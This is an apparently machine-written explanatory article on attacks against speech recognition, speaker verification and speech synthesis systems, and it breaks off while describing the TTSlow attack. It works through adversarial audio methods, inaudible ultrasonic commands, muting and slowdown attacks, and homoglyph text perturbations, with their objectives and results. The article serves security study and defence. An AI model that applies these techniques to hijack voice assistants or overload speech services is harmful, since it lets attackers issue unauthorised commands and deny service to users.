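# Security threats to real-time speech generation, and the case for audio security research

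## How machines speak in real time and what attackers can reach

In speech generation, a computer produces spoken audio. The older form, speech synthesis (or text-to-speech), turns written text into sound, such as navigation directions, audiobooks and alarm messages. In a newer form, a voice agent holds a conversation. It listens to a caller, works out a reply, speaks it within a few seconds, and may also act for the caller, for instance by booking a doctor's appointment.

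People can abuse real-time speech systems by feeding them input that makes them talk on and on or answer late, using them to speak in someone else's voice, or playing them sounds that change what they do. Researchers disagree about which of these dangers is the most serious and whether they deserve their own research field, which some call "audio security". Much of the disagreement comes down to what makes a system stop speaking, how long its listener waits for a reply, and which parts of it an attacker can reach.

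### One sentence on its way to the loudspeaker

Before a station's announcement system can read out "Train 16 leaves from platform 3", it has to turn the numbers into words. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, trained Google's Tacotron 2 model only on spelled-out text, with "sixteen" in place of "16", so a separate program has to convert any new sentence the same way. Many systems then convert the letters into phonemes, the units of sound in a language.

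An acoustic model turns the cleaned text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. In Tacotron 2, the spectrogram has 80 bands and one column, or frame, for every 12.5 milliseconds (ms) of speech, or 80 frames per second. The model computes the frames in order and uses each one as input for the next. Models like this, in which each piece of output depends on the earlier ones, are called autoregressive.

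A spectrogram leaves out part of the information in a sound wave, so another model, the vocoder, fills in what is missing and produces the wave. In Tacotron 2, the vocoder outputs 24,000 numbers per second.

The system then plays the speech, usually in short chunks, so that the listener hears the beginning while the computer is still working on the rest. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research voice agent in which the listener's device requests each chunk when it is ready to play it. The server generally generates audio faster than the device plays it, so unplayed chunks accumulate in a buffer. If the user interrupts, the server stops generating and empties the buffer.

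Newer designs rearrange these stages. In *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*, Kim, Kong and Son (2021) trained the acoustic model and the vocoder as one network, VITS, which security researchers still often test. Other models compress sound into a sequence of discrete symbols and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. *VOICESTAR* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model.

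A model that can speak in more than one voice needs another input besides the text, often a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers that specifies the voice. *SpeechT5* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extracts this list with a separate tool and joins it to the input of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the frames. In VITS, the embedding also feeds the component that sets the timing, and when Kim's group generated one short question in five voices, its length varied with the voice. An attacker might therefore tamper with the embedding to change either the voice or the length of the speech. Voice cloning is the synthesis of speech in a particular person's voice. According to Peng and colleagues, current models can do this with several seconds of reference speech, even if the speaker was absent from the training data.

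### What makes the speech end

People say the same sentence at different speeds, so the text alone does not determine how long the speech should last. A synthesis model therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and two rules are most common.

Tacotron 2 and SpeechT5 rely on a stop signal. With each frame, Tacotron 2 also predicts the probability that the utterance is complete, and it stops at the first frame where that probability exceeds 0.5. SpeechT5 uses the same mechanism, a small layer that reduces the decoder's internal state to a single number. The length isn't fixed in advance, so if the number stays low, the model keeps producing frames until an outside limit cuts it off. Stop prediction can fail even without an attacker. When Shen and colleagues reviewed Tacotron 2's errors on 100 test sentences, they found one such failure, on the sentence with the most characters.

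VITS instead has a duration predictor, which decides beforehand how long each sound will last. *FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which the predictor assigns 2, 2, 3 and 1 frames to four phonemes. The model stretches the sequence to eight frames and fills in all eight at once. To slow the speech down by a factor of 1.3, it multiplies the durations and rounds them to 3, 3, 4 and 1, which makes eleven frames. VITS draws the durations at random from a learned distribution, so the same sentence comes out a little longer or shorter each time, as it does when people speak. A predictor can still assign absurdly long durations, but the total is known before any sound is generated, so a program can check it against a limit.

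Autoregressive models usually determine the length of their speech by emitting a stop signal, but VoiceStar (Peng et al.) is a partial exception. The user sets the length beforehand, and the model tracks the fraction already produced. It still ends by emitting a stop signal, which it is trained to do when that fraction reaches 100%. Training doesn't guarantee that it will stop then, so an operator who wants a guarantee would also need a hard limit.

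### Why longer speech costs more

An autoregressive model must finish each frame before starting the next, so computing time is roughly the number of frames multiplied by the time per frame, plus a fixed start-up time. A parallel model such as FastSpeech or VITS processes all frames together, which modern graphics processors are built to do.

Ren and colleagues measured the difference on a single NVIDIA V100 processor. For outputs averaging about 560 frames, an autoregressive model took 6.7 seconds to make the spectrogram, or about 12 ms per frame, while FastSpeech took 0.025 seconds. Computing time rose steeply with output length for the autoregressive model but barely changed for FastSpeech. These figures are from 2019, and absolute speeds have since improved, but an autoregressive model's computing time still depends on output length by design. If its stop signal comes ten times too late,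 it does about ten times the work. Parallel models also need more memory and arithmetic to produce a longer wave, but they start out much faster. Kim and colleagues measured VITS at 67 times playback speed on one V100.

### From reading aloud to conversation

The common commercial design for a voice agent chains three models: speech recognition turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes the reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, built such a chain at Salesforce for an imaginary hospital receptionist. A detector treats 700 ms of silence as the end of the caller's turn. The final transcript then goes to the language model, which either writes an answer or calls one of five tools, for example to look up a patient or schedule an appointment. A buffer passes the answer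 to the synthesiser one complete sentence at a time, so the synthesiser can speak the first sentence while the language model writes the second. The group estimates that this overlap cuts the wait from about 1,600 ms to about 900 ms.

A speech language model takes speech in and produces speech out with no separate transcription stage. OpenAI's gpt-realtime is one example. *OpenAI Releases Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model & Realtime API Updates* (Jackson, 2025) contrasts it with services that join separate recognition and synthesis models, and names lower delay as one benefit. A speech language model also preserves tone of voice. Chen and colleagues point out that when separate models are chained, only text passes from one to the next, so the caller's emotion, rhythm and emphasis are lost.

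Passing plain text between the stages does help security, because the text is easy to log, filter and cut at a maximum length. A speech language model may offer fewer places to apply these controls. In practice the difference is smaller, because many speech language models still generate text internally. Qwen3-Omni, for example, has one part that writes text and another that turns it into speech. In both designs, more than one part can run on too long. The language model ends its text with its own stop signal, so an endless spoken answer can start with the model failing to end its text.

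### Two clocks

Engineers measure the speed of speech generation in two ways. Time to first audio is the delay between a request and the first sound the listener hears. In conversation, this delay starts when the user stops speaking. The real-time factor is the total computing time divided by the length of the audio produced, so a value below 1 means the system generates audio faster than it plays.

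*DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026), a system that combines speech and vision, produced 19.60 seconds of audio in one reply. The first audio arrived after 1.160 seconds and the last after 16.494 seconds, so the system generated the speech faster than it would play back.

- Time to first audio: 1.160 s
- Real-time factor: 16.494 ÷ 19.60 = 0.84
- End of playback: 1.160 + 19.60 = 20.76 s, more than four seconds after the last audio arrived

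The listener waits a little over a second and should then hear unbroken speech if the chunks arrive steadily. At a real-time factor well above 1, the buffer would empty and the voice would stall mid-sentence. Designers often apply the same test to a single chunk. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) produces speech in 80 ms frames, so each frame must be computed in less than 80 ms.

A reply that runs for minutes takes far more computing in total than a short one, but its first sound may arrive just as quickly. This matters for attacks on services that stream speech.

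### How long people wait

Developers cite limits on the delay listeners will tolerate with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents in health care, cites earlier research to argue that delays under one second feel fluid and longer pauses begin to disrupt conversation. People talking to each other leave gaps well below a second. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, puts the limit for live conversation at 500 ms. Both figures are rules of thumb, and they differ by a factor of two.

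Many systems miss both. Chen's group timed three phone apps on 13 March 2026, with five recordings for each. Two months later, OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-Realtime-2. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) presents it as OpenAI's first voice model able to reason at the level of GPT-5, and the DeepLearning.AI item gives its delay at different reasoning-effort settings. The fastest figure below comes from *Beyond Answering* (2026), which describes a research system for conversation about live video.

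| System | Time to first audio | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Research system for live video, one user | 0.34 s | *Beyond Answering*, on its own system |
| Qwen3-Omni, through a cloud service | 0.70 s | Qiu and colleagues |
| Salesforce's chained agent | 0.76 s | Qiu and colleagues, on their own system |
| GPT-Realtime-2, least to high effort | 1.12 to 2.33 s | *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* |
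| ChatGPT Voice app | 1.37 s | Chen and colleagues |
| Grok app | 2.31 s | Chen and colleagues |
| TASTE2 research agent | 2.70 s | Chen and colleagues, on their own system |
| Gemini Live app | 4.03 s | Chen and colleagues |

These figures do not all measure the same wait. The app timings cover everything between the user's last word and the reply, including the phone and the network. The Salesforce figure appears to cover much less. Its three listed parts (296 ms for the language model to begin, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for synthesis) add up to exactly 755 ms, which leaves no time for speech recognition. Adding the recogniser's median of 337 ms brings the total to more than one second, and the agent also has to wait for its 700 ms of silence. *AVTR-1* (2026), a system for talking avatars, adopts a published delay budget that allows 1,090 ms for the voice agent alone, which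 looks like a more realistic number for a chain.

The ChatGPT Voice timings alone ranged from 1.06 to 2.24 seconds, so an attack that adds half a second to a reply would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. To do damage through delay, an attacker needs many seconds of it or many requests.

### The attacker's vocabulary

A perturbation is a small change to an input that alters the model's behaviour but that people hardly notice. The attacker replaces an input *x* with *x* + *δ* and keeps the size of *δ* below some limit *ε*. What counts as small depends on the input. In text it may be one letter in twenty, and in audio a faint noise. In a speaker embedding it is a numerical distance, and since nobody reads or hears an embedding directly, the limit is a poor measure of what a person would notice. *TTSlow*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, perturbs both text and speaker embeddings to prolong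 synthetic speech.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (its internal parameters) and can calculate which tiny change to the input moves the output furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input using a model whose weights they have, then tries it on one whose weights they don't. Anyone can study white-box attacks on SpeechT5 because Ao and colleagues released the model and its code. A company that keeps its weights private faces black-box and transfer attacks, and results on public models apply to its model only to the extent that attacks transfer.

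What an attacker can reach also depends on the product. Anyone with an account can submit a recording to a service that clones voices, but outsiders can't alter the embeddings in a service that offers only fixed voices.

The table below sorts the points of access by what they put at risk. Availability means the service responds promptly and does not keep talking too long. Identity means a voice belongs to the person it seems to belong to. Content means the words are as intended. Control means an agent acts only for people entitled to instruct it.

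| What the attacker touches | How it comes within reach | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A request to the service, or a message or web page that an agent reads aloud | Availability, content |
| Reference voice or speaker embedding | An upload to a cloning service, or a recording of the victim found online | Identity; availability, if a change suppresses the stop signal |
| Incoming audio | A phone call, or any sound near the microphone | Control, content, availability |
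| Model weights | A download of a public model, or a break-in | All four, on any copy the attacker runs or alters; also allows white-box attacks for transfer |
| Finished audio | Any recording of the output | Identity, if the attacker strips out marks of synthetic origin; content, if the attacker edits the words |

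## How attacks on speech recognition led to audio security research

Research on attacking speech systems began with speech recognition. By the mid-2010s, phones and smart speakers were acting on spoken commands, often from any nearby device that could play audio, as *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) points out. An attacker could give commands just by playing a sound near the microphone. The main obstacle was that the owner would hear the command and cancel it, so most early work looked for commands the owner wouldn't notice.

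### Commands that people hear as noise

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made sounds that a phone would transcribe as a command but that its owner would take for noise. They improved on an earlier method by Vaidya and others, which exploited the way recognisers prepared their input. A typical recogniser cut the sound into slices of about 20 ms and reduced each slice to a few numbers describing its dominant frequencies. It discarded the rest, including some of the detail that people need to understand speech. The attacker computed those numbers for an ordinary spoken command, then rebuilt a sound from the numbers alone and added noise. The attacker kept a little more detail if the recogniser no longer transcribed the command correctly, and less if people could still understand it.

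In a black-box test, the group played three such commands to two phones running Google's recogniser, from about three metres away. The phones transcribed the commands correctly 60% of the time, compared with 85% for the same commands in ordinary speech. Online workers understood them 41% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary speech. Results varied widely by command. The phones transcribed "OK Google" correctly 95% of the time, while people understood it 22% of the time. For "Call 911", the figures were 40% for the phones and 94% for people. The researchers had thought their version of "Call 911" was unintelligible, which shows how hard it is for attackers who already know the words to judge whether others will understand them.

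The results were much stronger with white-box access. The group used the internal parameters of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, to design a sound from scratch, with far shorter phonemes than people produce. At first the command failed whenever a loudspeaker played it. They fixed this by repeatedly playing the sound, recording it and correcting the difference, which took 32 hours for one command. Sphinx then transcribed it correctly in 82 of 100 plays at a distance of half a metre. People transcribed the group's white-box commands 377 times, and only one transcription had the right meaning.

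An owner would still hear a strange noise, though. Sphinx also relied on older statistical methods that neural networks were already replacing, so the result was weak evidence about newer recognisers.

### Commands above the range of hearing

A year later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made the command inaudible. People cannot hear sound above about 20 kHz. The group took an ultrasonic tone above that limit and varied its strength in step with a recorded voice, as AM radio does with a radio wave. A perfect microphone circuit would ignore the result. In a real one, the output also contains a small part that depends on the square of the input:

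*s*_out = *A* · *s*_in + *B* · *s*_in²

Here *A* and *B* are hardware constants. To send a voice signal *m*, the attacker transmits (1 + *m*) times the ultrasonic tone. Squaring this produces some very high frequencies and the term *B*(½ + *m* + *m*²/2), which contains the original voice *m* at its normal, audible pitch. The device then filters out everything ultrasonic, as designed, and passes a slightly distorted voice command to the recogniser.

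The attack exploits the microphone, so it needs no knowledge of the recognition software. It worked on nearly all of 16 device models and seven recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The group counted an attempt as successful only if every word was recognized correctly. The attacker does need to know the device model, because the best ultrasonic frequency varies. Range also varied, from 2 cm to 175 cm. An Amazon Echo responded from 165 cm, while an iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake phrase, and only at 2 cm. Noise also made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise in the background but only 30% of the time with street noise.

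Siri posed an extra problem because it woke only to "Hey Siri" in its owner's voice, though it then accepted commands in any voice. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, which stood in for the owner's, and played it the wake phrase in 89 others. Thirty-five (39%) worked. They also spliced a working "Hey Siri" from recordings of the "owner" saying "he", "cake", "city" and "carry", which together contain every sound in the phrase.

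Because the weakness is in the hardware, manufacturers can fix it with microphones that suppress ultrasound. Software can also detect the attack. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, a 2021 defence that detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. EarArray relies on ultrasound fading faster with distance than audible sound does.

### One recording, two transcripts

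Both of these attacks produced a new sound. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead altered an existing recording so slightly that it sounded almost the same, yet the recogniser transcribed it as any phrase they chose. They had white-box access to their target, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that converts sound directly into letters.

They treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which a computer searches for the change *δ* that makes a total as small as possible:

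minimise |*δ*|² + *c* · *ℓ*(*x* + *δ*, *t*), with the loudness of *δ* relative to *x* at most *τ*

- *x* is the original recording, stored as 16,000 numbers per second, and *t* is the phrase the attacker wants.
- |*δ*|² is the total energy of the change, so the search favours small changes.
- *ℓ* measures how far the model is from transcribing *t*.
- *c* sets how much the second goal counts against the first.
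- *τ* is a cap on loudness, in decibels.

The term *ℓ* is the negative logarithm of the probability that DeepSpeech gives the phrase *t*, so it is large when *t* is unlikely and approaches zero as *t* becomes certain. DeepSpeech computes this probability from the probabilities it gives each letter fifty times per second. A speaker may hold a sound for several of these steps, so many letter sequences represent the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities.

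At each step, the program uses the model's weights to nudge every number in the recording in the direction that reduces the total. It takes up to 5,000 steps. Whenever it finds a change that works, it lowers the cap *τ* and continues until it can't find a quieter one.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong phrases as targets for each. The attack succeeded every time, producing a transcript that matched the target letter for letter. On average, the change to the audio was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which means its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

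They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, though this took a louder change. Making it transcribe nothing was easier than making it produce a particular phrase, and a change more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording was enough.

These altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker to a microphone, and even faint random noise could make them fail. Making them withstand such noise or MP3 compression required a change 10 to 15 decibels louder. Carlini and Wagner therefore called the real-world threat limited. They left open whether such a recording could work when played in a room, whether one change could work on any recording, and whether a change made for one recogniser would work on another. Much of the later work addresses these questions.

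### Songs, loudspeakers and closed systems

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in music, which people already play near their devices. They had white-box access to Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that uses a neural network to identify the sounds in each short slice of audio. They altered each song until the network's output for part of it matched its output for a spoken command. They made more than 200 altered songs from 26 originals and 12 commands. Kaldi transcribed the commands perfectly when it received the files directly.

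They added random noise during the optimisation so that the command in each song would survive some distortion when played through a loudspeaker. They then played two commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them on an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate, which counts words rather than complete commands, ranged from 60% to 96%.

The songs had to be changed much more for the hidden commands to work through a loudspeaker. In the files sent directly to Kaldi, the change had less than 4% of the song's power. In the loudspeaker versions, the group's figures imply roughly 70%. None of the 204 people in the group's listening study could make out a word of any hidden command, but about 65% of responses to the loudspeaker versions reported something abnormal. Many listeners blamed the speaker or the radio. A device's owner might well do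 the same, so the attack may not need to be inaudible to work.

The songs partly transferred to speech recognition systems from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose internals the group could not see. The company's phone keyboard and online transcription service both recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time. "Airplane mode on" scored 66% on the transcription service and zero on the keyboard. The group also broadcast "open the door" over FM radio, and nearby phones running dictation software displayed the words but did not act on them. None of the songs they tried transferred to DeepSpeech, which is built differently from Kaldi.

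### Hiding a change behind louder sounds

Carlini and Wagner's limit on loudness is the same for every part of a recording, but human hearing is more sensitive to some parts than others. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies impossible to hear, an effect called masking. MP3 compression saves space by discarding masked sounds. An attacker can instead put the change where the recording will mask it, which lets the change carry more energy without becoming more noticeable.

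In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the hearing thresholds from MP3 in white-box attacks on Kaldi. The thresholds set how much sound the attacker can add at each moment and frequency before people notice, and the program scales its changes to match. In one example, Kaldi transcribed a newspaper sentence about a Disney project as an announcement by a space invader.

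Hiding the change made the attack harder. The group measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words in the target. Without the thresholds, the rate was 1.4%, but the noise was clearly audible. With one setting of the thresholds, the rate rose to 64%. It fell to 36% when the program first matched each sound of the target phrase to the parts of the recording that suited it best. With the best settings, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for ten seconds of audio. In listening tests, people understood the original speech as well as before and never heard the hidden phrase.

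The group fed its files directly into the recogniser and assumed perfect transmission, so it did not show that the attack would work on an Amazon Echo in a living room. The attack could still worry owners of smart speakers, especially since the group had partly reverse-engineered an Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a Google recogniser that uses a neural network for the whole task. They replaced the usual penalty for loudness with a penalty for audibility:

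minimise *ℓ*_net(*x* + *δ*, *y*) + *α* · average over frequencies of max(*p* − *θ*, 0)

The first term measures how far Lingvo is from transcribing the target phrase *y*. In the second, *p* is the strength of the change at a given frequency and *θ* is the masking threshold there. Only the amount by which *p* exceeds *θ* adds to this term. The program increases *α* while the attack is working, to make the change harder to hear, and reduces it when the attack fails.

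Starting with this formula proved difficult, so the program first finds a small change that fools Lingvo and then moves it under the threshold. Qin and colleagues report success on every full-sentence target, and they confirmed in a human study that the changes were effectively imperceptible. Like the Kaldi attack, this one required white-box access.

They also tried to make the recordings work when played aloud in a room. Software simulated the echoes in many rooms of different sizes, and the program searched for a change to the audio that worked on average across them. The method worked in simulation, but the group did not claim that it worked with a real loudspeaker and microphone. Louder changes worked in more rooms but were easier to hear.

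By 2019, none of these altered recordings was at once inaudible, effective in a real room and reliable against a recogniser whose internals the attacker couldn't see. DolphinAttack came closest, but it needed an ultrasonic speaker near a vulnerable microphone.

### Making recognition fail

An attacker may only want a voice assistant to stop working. This denial-of-service attack is easier than forcing a specific transcript in that any wrong one will do, but harder in that the attacker doesn't know what the user will say or when.

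In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) from Nokia Bell Labs, KAIST and TU Delft made a faint sound that plays continuously near the device and mixes with whatever people say. A recogniser's neural network normally responds to each word with a distinctive pattern of activity. The group optimised their sound to activate the network indiscriminately, which makes those patterns harder to tell apart. They repeatedly shifted the sound in time during optimisation so that it would work whenever someone spoke. They needed white-box access, but they didn't have to make a new sound for each word or speaker.

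They tested the attack in an office on a small model that recognises 35 spoken words. Two loudspeakers took turns playing the user's speech from about 30 cm away, while a phone next to the microphone repeated one second of the attack sound. The table gives the share of 100 words the model got wrong at the louder of two settings.

| Loudspeaker playing the user's words | No attack | Random noise | AudiDoS |
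|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus 5X phone | 37% | 48% | 78% |
| Portable speaker | 20% | 48% | 74% |

The attack clearly had a larger effect than random noise of the same strength. But the model was weak even before the attack, getting a fifth to a third of the words wrong.

The group also attacked DeepSpeech2, which transcribes whole sentences, but only by mixing the audio files on a computer. On one set of audiobook recordings, the word error rate rose from 24% to 98% at the quieter setting. Random noise alone raised it to 86%, so most of the increase did not require a specially designed sound. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a person close to the attacking phone could hear a low noise. Their experiments support the claim that one sound can disrupt many different words, but do not show that it would disable a commercial assistant for everyone in a room.

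Five years later, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made a speech recogniser produce no output. Whisper, a model that OpenAI released publicly, ends its output with a stop signal, as Tacotron 2 does. The group used white-box access to find a 0.64-second sound that, placed before a recording, makes Whisper emit the stop signal immediately. It muted the model on more than 97% of speech samples. This result answers one of Carlini and Wagner's questions by showing that a single short sound can work on almost any recording, and it fits their finding that silence is an easier target than words.

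AudiDoS causes wrong answers and the muting attack makes Whisper finish early, but neither slows the system down. Attackers can also delay the stop signal, as SlothSpeech did in 2023 by making recognisers produce needlessly long transcripts.

### Checking who is speaking

Meanwhile, other researchers studied speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the expected person. A bank might use it to identify a caller, and Siri uses a simple version when it checks the wake phrase. The usual attack is spoofing, in which the attacker presents a recording or imitation of that person's voice. Zhang and colleagues cite Mukhopadhyay and others, who built a model of a victim's voice from samples and used it to fool verification systems.

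This community organised earlier and more formally than the people attacking speech recognition. In 2015 it held the first ASVspoof challenge, named after automatic speaker verification. Every team receives the same set of genuine and fake recordings and builds detectors to tell them apart. The final test includes fakes made by methods the teams did not see during training, and each edition has broadened the scope of the challenge.

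| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic speech, and recordings converted from one person's voice to another's |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings of the real speaker |
| 2019 | Both kinds of attack in one challenge, with newer neural synthesis |
| 2021 | Speech sent over telephone networks, and a separate task on fakes in compressed online audio |
| 2024 (ASVspoof 5) | Crowdsourced speech from about 2,000 people, and perturbations designed to defeat the defences |

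The last addition brought the two lines of research together. Researchers had been using perturbations against speaker verification since at least 2018, and *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* covered both speech and speaker recognition in 2019. But ASVspoof's first four editions mainly tested detectors on fakes made to imitate a voice. A detector that does well on those may still fail against an attacker who studies it and adjusts the fake to get past it.

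The challenges gave this line of work a common test, since detectors entered in the same edition are scored the same way on the same recordings. The attacks on speech recognition had no such test. Carlini and Wagner counted exact transcripts, Yuan and colleagues counted words, and Gong and colleagues counted errors, each on a different model, so their success rates can't be ranked against one another.

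### What researchers had not attacked by 2024

Almost all of this work targeted systems that identify what someone said or who said it. Speech synthesis was mostly a tool for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues used it to wake Siri, and Yuan and colleagues could use any text-to-speech program to produce the commands they hid in songs. ASVspoof used it to make fake speech. Few researchers asked what a hostile sentence or a tampered speaker embedding might do to the synthesiser itself.

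This was understandable because a recogniser's mistake could open a web page or place a call, and a verifier's mistake could let in an impostor. A synthesiser that read a sentence badly seemed to produce only a bad recording. That assumption was weaker for services that generate speech live, where a synthesiser that fails to stop keeps using computing time.

Delay also received little attention. Experiments on speech recognition counted wrong words, missing transcripts and accepted commands. SlothSpeech was an exception because it measured how much extra work an input caused. Research on attacking speech language models was only beginning.

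## The view that slowing speech down is a security threat

In July 2024, Gao and colleagues in Singapore and Taiwan asked whether a tiny change to a speech synthesiser's input could slow it down. Engineers had made synthesis much faster, but they had mostly measured its speed on ordinary sentences. The group used the term "efficiency robustness" for a model's ability to stay fast when someone tampers with its input, and argued that lacking it is a security problem.

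They gave three examples. If a bank's spoken fraud warning comes late, the fraudster has more time. If a home security system is slow to announce a fire or an intruder, people may get hurt. If a car's navigation system gives an instruction too late, the driver may be in danger. In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) had already made a similar argument about speech recognition, using the example of a self-driving car that has an accident because it takes too long to process its driver's instruction.

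These scenarios are the researchers' own, and neither group describes a case in which hostile input delayed a real alarm, warning or instruction. Both groups also say little about how an attacker would reach the system. A fire alarm probably speaks a fixed sentence that no outsider can edit. The bank's fraud warning is a more plausible target because it may read out a merchant's name or a payment reference, which a fraudster can choose.

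A more general argument is that a latency attack can overload a server with relatively few requests. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with traffic, and the operator responds by limiting how many requests each user can send. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latency attack can often get past such limits, because one request of normal size and appearance makes the model do far more work. If a server can synthesise 100 normal sentences a minute and a hostile sentence takes four times the work, 25 hostile sentences will keep it busy for that minute. The model may also still give the right answer, so an operator who monitors only answer quality may miss the attack.

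### From sponge examples to speech recognition

The idea came from research on text and images. In 2020, researchers introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. They had noticed that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computing. A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and its work grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes. In one of their examples, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven if one letter is wrong, while a 16-character string of letters and slashes becomes 16.

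The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service without access to its internals. A program sent texts of 50 characters, timed the responses and used the slowest texts to produce new ones. Gu and colleagues list the result as a rise in response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase is largely because the starting figure is so small, and six seconds is a better guide to what a user would notice. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. Microsoft later helped the researchers add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

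Image models were much harder to slow down. Their energy use rose by only 1 to 3%, because they resize every image to the same dimensions and do nearly the same amount of computation each time. The models most at risk were those that generate text with no fixed length.

Later attacks therefore targeted the stop signal directly. NMTSloth, which Gu and colleagues describe as a forerunner of the speech attacks, changes a single character or token in a sentence so that a translation model keeps generating text. Across three public systems, this increased translation time on a CPU by 85% to 3,153%. The models' settings made such long outputs possible. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs.

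SlothSpeech applied the same idea to speech recognition. Some recognisers always produce a fixed number of letters and discard the extras, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the content of the audio. Others generate one token at a time until they emit a stop signal, and Haque and colleagues attacked three of these with white-box access. Their program adds a faint noise to a recording and adjusts it over 100 steps, keeping it small while making the stop signal less likely throughout the transcript. It also tries to raise the probability of the second most likely token at the final position, where the stop signal had ranked first.

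The results differed greatly between models. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the averages were as follows.

| Recogniser | Tokens, normal → attacked | Time, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22 → 1,001 | 218 → 8,722 ms |
| Whisper | 23 → 43 | 376 → 637 ms |

Under attack, Speech2Text took 40 times as long, and a delay of nearly nine seconds would ruin any conversation. Its time per token hardly changed (about 10 ms before the attack, 9 ms during it), so the delay came entirely from the extra tokens. But the output ran to 1,001 tokens, the limit Haque and colleagues had set. With a limit of 100, the same attack would have taken less than a second. Gu and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, noting that when an attack runs to a configured limit, the reported slowdown reflects that limit as much as the attack.

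The attack delayed Whisper by only about a quarter of a second on average, which a user would struggle to distinguish from normal variation. Its worst case, on another set of recordings, was six seconds. The group did not explain why Whisper was so much less affected. Speech2Text sometimes failed even without an attack. At least one unaltered recording from a third collection, OpenSLR, made it run to 1,001 tokens.

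### How TTSlow makes a synthesiser talk for longer

Gao and colleagues took this approach from recognition to synthesis. They state the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise len *f*(*x* + *δ*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the synthesiser, len is the length of its output, *x* is either the text or the speaker embedding, and *δ* is the attacker's change to *x*.

Speech length goes up in whole steps, so most tiny changes to the input don't affect it, and a program can't use them to find which direction leads to longer speech. The group therefore replaced length with a loss, a number that changes smoothly and gets smaller as longer speech becomes more likely. They needed two losses because the two models they attacked end their speech in different ways.

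SpeechT5 predicts the probability *p* that the utterance is complete as it goes along. Its loss penalises each prediction by

−log(1 − *p*)

which is close to zero when the model is confident that it should continue. At *p* = 0.1 the penalty is 0.11, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 2.30. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the stop probability down wherever it is high.

VITS has no stop signal to suppress, so the attack's loss is the negative sum of the durations that the model's duration predictor assigns. Lowering this loss makes the planned speech longer.

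The attacker can reduce either loss by changing the speaker embedding or the text. An embedding is a list of numbers, so small changes are easy to make. In each of 100 steps, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the loss, and moves it by 0.1 in that direction. If the embedding is then more than *ε* from the original, the program moves it back to the nearest point within that limit. One version of the attack measures the overall distance from the original, and another measures the largest change to any single number.

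Text is harder because there is nothing between a "V" and a "T". But the model represents each character by its own list of numbers, *E*, and the program can use those to estimate what a replacement would do:

estimated effect of replacing *t* with *t̂* = sum over *j* of (*E*(*t̂*) − *E*(*t*))_*j* × (slope of the loss in direction *j*)

The program uses these estimates to generate 100 candidate texts for each kind of change. It discards any that break the limits, keeps the best three and repeats the process from those. It may alter up to 5% of the characters, which is seven in a sentence of about 140. One kind of change swaps a character for any other, and the second swaps it for a homoglyph, which looks the same or nearly the same but has a different computer code.

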